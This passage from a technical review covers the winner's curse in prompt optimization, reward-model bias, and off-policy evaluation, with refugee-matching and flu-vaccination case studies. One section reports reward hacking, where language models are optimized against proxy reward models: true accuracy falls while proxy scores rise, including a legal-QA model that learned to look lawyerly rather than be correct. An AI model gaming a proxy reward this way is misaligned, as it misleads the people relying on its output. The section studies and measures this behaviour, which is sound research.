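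ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reusing 40 items to decide which changes to adopt and auditing those decisions on 120 others. In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it greatly raised accuracy. Over five runs per model, 42% of the changes that greedy acceptance adopted for the 1.5B model and 30% of those it adopted for the 3B model showed no gain in the audit. PACE adopted only the removal of the harmful instruction. Both methods raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 57 points. For the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference could be chance.

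This experiment is weak evidence for the 5% guarantee, because no false adoptions among five is compatible with a true share of up to 45%, and a 57-point gain is easy to detect. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items performed the same, so the main experiment doesn't show an advantage for betting. PACE did stop early and used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18.

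In the second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. Over three runs per model, greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these changes showed no gain in the audit. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run. Under greedy acceptance, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy (standard deviation 3.0), while the largest lost none.

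### Why the two studies disagree

Hu and Tang argue that PACE's guarantee fails in the loops they study because their system picks the best of four rewrites before testing it, and the winner has probably had good luck on the test items. With fresh items, a Bonferroni correction would fix this by raising the required wealth from 20 to 80, which takes eleven straight wins to reach. The problem doesn't arise in ZayxShawn's own experiments, where the model proposes only one change per round.

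Reusing items affects both studies. The proof assumes that a candidate no better than the current instruction has at most a one-half probability of winning each item on which they differ, but past decisions on the same items can push this probability either way. Lock-in lowers it, and writing a candidate in response to failures on those items may raise it. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem covers each candidate separately and treats reuse as a question for experiments. Even with fresh items, a run that tests 100 useless candidates could adopt up to five on average.

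Hu and Tang's early runs showed greedy acceptance lowering accuracy, as ZayxShawn had found, but their pre-registered runs didn't replicate the effect. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loss was 5.4 points over three exploratory runs and 0.6 points (standard error 0.7) over eight pre-registered ones. These runs don't directly test ZayxShawn's result, which was clearest for a smaller model whose answers were random. The studies agree better on how often greedy acceptance adopts a harmful change. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs with 16 items, 19 of the 69 adopted changes (28%) lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 33% and 10% in ZayxShawn's controlled experiment.

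Much of the disagreement about strict tests arises because the available improvements differ in size. On TREC, the 1.5B model's first rewrites improved accuracy by about 7 points on average. If a rewrite changes the outcome on 15% of items, a 16-item set contains only 2.4 such items on average, so PACE can hardly ever collect eight wins. In Hu and Tang's replay of single decisions with 16 fresh items, PACE gained 0.02 points of accuracy per decision, while greedy acceptance lost 0.47. With 128 items, greedy acceptance did slightly better, gaining 0.50 points against PACE's 0.43. Hu and Tang didn't run PACE through whole loops. A related betting test adopted nothing in three exploratory TREC runs with 16 items, in which greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. A strict test protects a system that has little left to gain, but it can block progress when many moderate improvements remain.

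### One winner or the whole tuning procedure

The held-out check estimates how well one particular prompt performs. A researcher comparing optimizers may want to know how well an optimizer does on average, across all the prompts it might return. Suppose an optimizer returns a prompt with a true accuracy of 80% when tuned on six of every ten development sets, and a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% when tuned on the other four. Its average accuracy is 76%, although neither prompt has that accuracy. A company that has already run the optimizer wants to know the accuracy of the prompt it is about to use, which is either 80% or 70%.

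In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the target should be the tuning procedure's value. Estimating it directly would require running the tuner on many development sets. Their method, SIREN, starts after a single tuning run. It freezes a shortlist of the prompts or programs the tuner kept and uses questions the tuner never saw.

SIREN splits these questions randomly into halves, ten times over. In each split, let $S_k$ be candidate $k$'s accuracy on the first half and $T_k$ its accuracy on the second. SIREN gives each candidate the weight

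$$q_k = \frac{e^{S_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}},$$

computes $\sum_k q_k T_k$, and averages the results over the ten splits. The weights come from one half and the accuracies from the other, so each split is ordinary data splitting and has no winner's curse. The number estimates the performance of a system that picks candidate $k$ with probability $q_k$.

The ten results share the same questions, so treating them as independent would give a wrong standard error. SIREN computes each question's contribution to the final estimate, both directly through the $T_k$ and indirectly through the weights. It then multiplies each centred contribution by a random normal number and sums the products. It repeats this 2,000 times and uses the spread of the sums to set the interval. The calculation relies on a linear approximation, which requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. If each split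 simply picked the top scorer, a single question could reverse the choice between two close candidates. In simulations, picking the top scorer lowered coverage to 89.8% near ties, while smooth weights kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

### What SIREN's interval covers

When the number of questions is large, the interval covers the average performance of this weighted choice from the frozen shortlist over new draws of questions. It doesn't account for random variation in the tuning run that produced the shortlist, so it isn't an interval for the tune-then-deploy procedure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also reran the tuner on new data, but they don't claim that the two targets are equivalent. They leave fully open-ended search to future work.

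The weighted choice also differs from what most developers would do, which is to deploy the best candidate. In the main experiments $\tau = 1$, and accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are almost equal. With ten candidates spaced evenly from 20% to 30% accuracy, the best gets a weight of 10.5% and the worst 9.5%. The weighted average accuracy is 25.1%, compared with 30% for the best candidate. A smaller $\tau$ brings the target closer to the best candidate's accuracy but makes the weights change more abruptly near ties.

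This affects the main results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on its maths and law questions, using two tuners and four budgets, for 176 combinations in total. The shortlists had six or ten candidates, and the evaluation used more than a thousand questions. The next table shows how far the estimates were from the weighted choice's value, in percentage points, and how often each method led to the same conclusion as that value about whether tuning beat the default prompt.

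| Subject and tuner | Winner's score, average error | SIREN, average error | Winner's score, correct direction | SIREN, correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

Most of the difference in the table comes from the choice of target, not the winner's curse. One model scored 19.6% on maths with its default prompt. After tuning, the best prompt scored 21.4% and may well be better than the default, but the weighted choice had a value of 19.3%, which is worse. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the mean absolute errors were 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of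 176 cases. The winner's curse was small here because the shortlists were short and the evaluation set was large and new to the tuner, whereas Hu and Tang's loops scored 80 rewrites on the same 16 items.

Of the three studies, only SIREN's measured interval coverage. Hu and Tang measured the bias and typical error of the estimated gain, which tests whether data splitting is unbiased but not whether an interval around the estimate has the right coverage. ZayxShawn counted false adoptions but had too few decisions to check a 5% rate, and offers no guarantee for a whole run. None of the studies tried the reusable holdout or the Ladder inside a loop, or checked an interval conditional on which instruction won. All three graded answers against a key or by running code, so the selection score was an unbiased measure of the true reward for any candidate fixed in advance.

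## Estimates that come from a learned reward model

A learned reward model, unlike an answer key, can give biased estimates even for a candidate fixed in advance. The methods covered so far correct for selecting the highest estimate, but nearly all of them assume that each estimate is unbiased before selection.

### Noise and bias

Let $r(x,a)$ be the true reward of action $a$ in situation $x$, such as a response to a prompt. Let $\hat r(x,a)$ be the reward model's prediction and $\delta = \hat r - r$ its error. Averaging over situations and over the actions that a policy $\pi$ chooses gives

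$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta].$$

A policy's estimated value is its true value plus the model's average error on the actions the policy chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses this identity to explain why an accurate model can give a badly wrong evaluation. Developers usually check a model on data from the old policy, where the average error may be close to zero. The new policy tends to choose actions with high predictions, and a disproportionate share of those predictions are too high.

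Now suppose the developers collected new judgements and refitted the model many times, and let $\bar r$ be the average prediction. The error then has two parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{(\hat r - \bar r)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar r - r)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

Data splitting corrects for the noise in a learned reward model but not for its bias. If developers train the policy against one model and evaluate it with another, fitted to independent judgements, the second model's noise averages to zero on the chosen actions. Both models have the same bias, so any estimated reward the policy gained by exploiting that bias in the first model also appears in the second.

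Bias can come from misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the truth; from regularization, which keeps the model simple so that it doesn't fit noise; or from inputs unlike any in the training data, where the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates. More data of the same kind never removes the bias from misspecification, and it removes the other two biases only if it includes enough of the actions that the new policy prefers.

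### A straight line fitted to a peak

Bastani and colleagues give an example without any noise. A treatment can have any strength $t$ between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=0.9$, then drops in a straight line back to 0 at $t=1$. The analyst has unlimited observations at strengths drawn uniformly at random, and fits a line through the origin, $\hat r(t) = \beta t$. Least squares gives

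$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t\,r(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{0.3167}{0.3333} = 0.95.$$

The mean squared error is 0.0325, compared with a variance of 0.083 in the outcomes. The optimizer picks the strength with the highest prediction, $t=1$, where the line predicts 0.95 but the true outcome is 0. Moving the peak closer to $t=1$ lowers the mean squared error but increases the error at the chosen strength. With the peak at 0.99, the mean squared error falls to 0.0033, but the line predicts 0.995 at $t=1$, where the true outcome is still 0.

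Splitting the data changes nothing when the data are unlimited, because each half gives the same line. In a finite sample the lines would differ slightly, and an interval would reflect only that difference. Fitting a second line to 1,000 fresh observations gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.92 to 0.98 for the outcome at $t=1$, which narrows to 0.94 to 0.96 with 10,000 observations. Both intervals cover 0.95, the value the line would predict with unlimited data.

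An interval built from a reward model's scores therefore covers the policy's expected score, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$ or $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar r]$, and is informative about the true reward only if the bias is small. This applies to splitting and to the Bonferroni, conditional, hybrid and zoom intervals. Bastani and colleagues point out that such corrections work for a company that gives each of several treatments to a random group and compares the group averages, which are unbiased, but don't carry over to a model that predicts the best treatment for each individual. The KL bound limits errors of every kind, but a developer can use it only if they know how large the errors against the true reward are under the starting policy.

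### Regularization when one action is rare

The problem can occur even when the model is correctly specified, as another example by Bastani and colleagues shows. An agency sends refugees to location A or B. Each refugee has one characteristic $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the outcome in either location is $bx$ plus noise, for some positive $b$. Every assignment has the same expected outcome because location has no effect on it.

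The model has one coefficient for $x$ and another for $x$ in location B. In the past, nearly everyone went to B, where the two coefficients are added together, so the data determine only their sum, $b$. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients, gives each one $b/2$, because $2(b/2)^2$ is smaller than $b^2$. The model then correctly predicts $bx$ in location B but wrongly predicts $bx/2$ in location A.

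The optimizer sends refugees with negative $x$ to A, where the model predicts half the disadvantage. On average the predicted gain is

$$\frac b2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|x|\,\mathbf 1\{x<0\}\big] = \frac{b}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.2\,b,$$

and the true gain is zero. A second model, fitted to fresh data, splits the coefficient in the same way and confirms the gain.

The remaining bias depends on the penalty. If 1% of past refugees went to A and data are unlimited, a penalty weight of 0.1 overstates the gain by $0.18b$, although the model's mean squared error on past data is only $0.005b^2$. A weight of 0.01 overstates it by $0.13b$ and a weight of 0.001 by $0.03b$. But with limited data, a smaller penalty makes the coefficients depend more heavily on the few refugees who went to A. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that with a correctly specified model the problem disappears as data accumulate,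 but in their theorem it persists because location A becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

The model can also underestimate the gain. Suppose $x$ matters only in location B, and everyone in A gets an outcome of zero on average. Past data would look almost the same, ridge regression would give the same coefficients, and the optimizer would choose the same policy with the same predicted gain of $0.2b$, but the true gain would be $0.4b$. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the policy is useless or twice as good as predicted.

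### How common the practice is

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fit a model, use it to optimize a decision and report the improvement. A language model screened 875 search results, and the researchers read the 111 that remained. Of the 55 papers that qualified, 53 estimated the improvement with a model, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose the decision. Twenty-five papers defended the estimate by the model's predictive accuracy and 19 by its stability across subsamples, although a model with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a peak, can also be stable. Only four fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. The survey counted only methods, so it doesn't show how many of the reported improvements were wrong.

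The study simulated refugee matching in the United States to measure how large the error can be. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, with no interaction between the two. When every location is full, reassigning refugees therefore changes who finds work but not the expected number who do. The study trained models on 33,000 refugees, used the models to assign 1,000 others among 43 locations, and repeated the evaluation 250 times.

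Boosted decision trees, which Kirk Bansak and colleagues used in a 2018 proposal for refugee matching, predicted false employment gains of around 60% in the simulation. Published estimates of the gains from real data range from 22% to 75%. A lasso model and random forests gave smaller false gains, but the models ranked differently in other versions of the simulation. Refitting the models on resampled data didn't reliably reduce the false gains. The lasso's grew, the boosted trees' shrank but stayed large, and the random forests' mostly disappeared in this simulation but not in others.

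Inverse propensity weighting, which uses only refugees whose past location matches the new assignment, was right on average but very noisy. If the 43 locations were equally common, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match, and their employment rate would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues consider such medium-sized datasets the most dangerous, because they are large enough for a model to look accurate but too small for an unbiased check to detect its errors.

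### Measuring over-optimization

With language models, developers can watch the error grow by increasing the optimization step by step and measuring both the score and the true reward. In best-of-n sampling, the average true reward is the average of $g$ at the highest score drawn, where $g(s)$ is the average true reward of the starting policy's responses that score $s$. Drawing more responses always raises the average true reward if $g$ always increases, but eventually lowers it if $g$ falls among the top scores.

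The line fitted to a peak is an example of the second case. Suppose the starting policy draws $t$ uniformly, the predicted outcome is $0.95t$, and the system returns the draw with the highest prediction.

| Responses drawn | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Predicted and true reward rise together at first, so a developer who stopped at four responses would have made a real improvement and overestimated it only slightly. The model's average accuracy over all responses is a poor guide to where true reward starts to fall. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that, in training, performance depends on how accurate the score is among high-quality responses.

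Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed the pattern experimentally in 2022. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they optimized against reward models of several sizes, using best-of-n sampling and the reinforcement-learning method PPO, and also scored the results with a separate reference model. The optimized score kept rising while the reference score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the caveat that the reference model was a stand-in for human labels, so the experiment measured how far the two models' scores diverged.

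*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same decline for DPO, a method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Refitting the reward model to new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. They beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained a policy against them. A validation score, like the mean squared error of the fitted line, averages over responses that the policy will produce less often as it is optimized.

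Combining several reward models is a common remedy. Their disagreement reveals noise, but not the bias shared by models of the same kind fitted to the same kind of data. In the peak example, every model in the ensemble would be the same line.

A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the true reward plus a constant. This score ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling never does harm, but the estimated value of every policy is off by that constant. The paper also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues that describes four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a decline, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a rise.

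The harm can begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions by reinforcement learning with a proxy reward, a score used in place of correct answers, and measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions during training.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Score for looking lawyerly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% | 0.92 |
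| 45 | −0.088 | 33% | 0.94 |

A test on 84 questions gives a rough measurement, but a larger comparison on 320 held-out questions leaves little doubt that the final model was less accurate than the original. It got 141 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 4 right that the original had missed. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon.

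The KL bound needs the total divergence over a response, but the run probably logged an average per token (a word or part of a word). The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If that were the divergence of whole responses from the starting policy, accuracy at steps 15 and 45 could differ by at most about 8 points, but measured accuracy fell by 17.

### New labels on the final policy's own outputs

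The most direct way to get a valid interval is to run the final policy on new prompts and measure the true reward of its outputs. The average of these labels is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, and calculating it doesn't use a reward model. With 1,000 yes/no labels, the 95% interval has a half-width of at most 3.1 percentage points, no matter how complicated the policy is or how long the optimizer ran.

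The reward model can still make the interval shorter. The developer scores a large number $N$ of the policy's outputs with the model, labels $n$ others by hand, and computes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat r_i + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j - \hat r_j).$$

The first term estimates $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$ and the second estimates $-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]$, so the model's error cancels on average whether it is noise or bias. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the labels and 0.3 for the differences $r_j - \hat r_j$, then 1,000 labels and a very large $N$ give a half-width of 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 from the labels alone. A poor reward model widens the interval, but the interval remains valid.

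If human raters overrate long answers, new ratings from the same raters repeat the error, so the interval covers the average rating rather than the answer's true quality. As with any held-out data, the developer can use the new ratings only once.

### Importance weighting

Developers who can't collect new labels may have old ones, from responses that the starting policy $\pi_0$ gave. Importance weighting, the general form of inverse propensity weighting, multiplies each old reward by $w = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$. This corrects the average, because

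$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,r] = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,r(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

The developer must know the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes. The new policy must also not depend on the rewards used to evaluate it, so the developer still has to split the data. For language models, software can compute both policies' probabilities exactly, which is seldom possible when people made the decisions.

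Augmented importance weighting averages the reward model's predictions for the new policy, then adds the average of $w(r - \hat r)$ over the old data. This correction removes the model's error on average, so any reward model gives a valid estimate, and a more accurate one gives a shorter interval.

The weights vary more for longer responses, because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. Suppose that at every token the starting policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and the new policy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. The average squared weight is then $0.55^2/0.5 + 0.45^2/0.5 = 1.01$ for one token and $1.01^T$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The developer needs about $1.01^T$ times as many labelled responses as it would if the new policy had written them.

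The factor is 2.7 for 100 tokens, 145 for 500, and about 21,000 for 1,000. If the reward model explains 90% of the variation in the true reward, the augmented version needs about a tenth as many samples, but the factor for 1,000 tokens is still about 2,100. A smaller change in the policy helps much more. If the new policy chooses the options 51% and 49% of the time, the factor for 1,000 tokens is only 1.5.

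### Refugee matching on real data

After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the refugee-matching researchers re-evaluated their proposal without relying on the learned reward model. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) uses records from an American resettlement agency whose past assignments were close to random. The next table gives estimated employment gains, in percentage points, over observed rates of about 34%. The middle row combines small locations into one to avoid very large weights.

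| Assignment | Model's estimate | Augmented weighting (95% interval) | Plain weighting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| 2018 models, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Newer models | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

The model's estimates are not consistently higher than the others, and the researchers conclude that the winner's curse didn't produce the original results. They suggest that regularization made their models understate the differences between locations, as ridge regression does in the example where $x$ matters only in location B. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because every interval in the table also contains half of the model's estimate. The results don't contradict the simulation, which showed that the method reports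 gains where none exist but did not establish whether real gains exist.

Better evidence came from new outcomes. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report on 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, that Switzerland placed between 2020 and 2023. Each case was randomly assigned to receive its recommended canton either from the algorithm or from a procedure that ignored employment predictions. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the algorithm couldn't gain by sending more people to places with more jobs. Over three years, adults in the algorithm's group were employed for 2.2 percentage points more of the time (95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33) than adults in the other group, who were employed 22.3% of the time.

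The original model-based Swiss calculation from 2018 predicted that employment in the third year would rise by 11 points, but the closest measure in the trial rose by 4.6 (interval from 0.8 to 8.5). The winner's curse may explain part of the gap, but the deployed system also had fewer predictors, stricter quotas and no information about who would arrive next.

For the deployed policy, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points among people who arrived in 2022 and 2023, and the measured gain was 3.9. The model also predicted a gain among 2020 and 2021 arrivals, but the trial found none distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which made the labour market unlike the one in the training data. They didn't plan the comparison between periods in advance. If they are right, the model was reasonable in one period and biased in the other, and nothing in its predictions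 indicated the change.

### Choosing a policy that the evaluation can confirm

The case of one treatment and a control shows how inference-aware policy optimization, which Bastani and colleagues proposed in October 2025, trades predicted improvement against the expected z-score. For patient $n$ of $N$, let $\tau_n$ be the treatment's effect, $\eta_n$ the variance of the weighted estimate of that effect, and $\alpha_n$ the change in the probability of treatment. The policy's average gain and the variance of its estimate are

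$$\frac1N\sum_n \tau_n\alpha_n \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_n \eta_n\alpha_n^2.$$

Minimizing the variance for a given gain makes $\alpha_n$ proportional to $\tau_n/\eta_n$, until the probability reaches 0 or 1. The policy changes most for patients whose effects are large and easy to measure, and stays near the old policy for the rest.

Suppose a trial gave each of 200 patients a treatment with probability one half, and the treatment's effect is 0.5 for everyone. $\eta_n$ is 1 for 100 of the patients and 9 for the other 100. Treating everyone gains 0.25 over the trial's policy, with an expected z-score (the gain divided by its standard error) of 3.2. The policy with the highest expected z-score always treats the first group and treats patients in the second with probability 0.56. It gains only 0.14, but its expected z-score is 5.3.

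Bastani and colleagues tested the new method on a trial in which a pharmacy chain sent patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They fitted the model to about 475,000 patients and held out 203,000. The model predicted that sending each patient the best message for them would raise vaccinations by 20%. Importance weighting on the held-out patients gave an estimated rise of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. A policy from the new method also had an estimated rise of about 3.5%, but it was significant at the 95% level. Another had an estimated rise about half as large, significant at the 99% level.

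The model's predictions for these policies were also far too high, so the method changes which policy is evaluated but doesn't replace the evaluation. Bastani and colleagues identify the two policies by the level at which they passed. If they chose these policies after seeing the held-out results, the stated levels don't account for that choice. Their advice avoids this problem by having the analyst choose the desired gain and z-score before the evaluation, then use a formula to turn these into a single policy to test.

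In a simulation of refugee matching where no assignment could help, none of the method's policies showed a significant gain. When locations suited people slightly differently, the policy with the highest predicted gain failed the test, while the method found policies with similar gains that passed at up to the 99% level. Pessimistic training methods, which maximize a lower confidence bound on the reward, also discourage moves into regions with little data. But a lower bound that accounts only for the reward model's noise ignores its bias, so the final policy still needs to be evaluated against the true reward.
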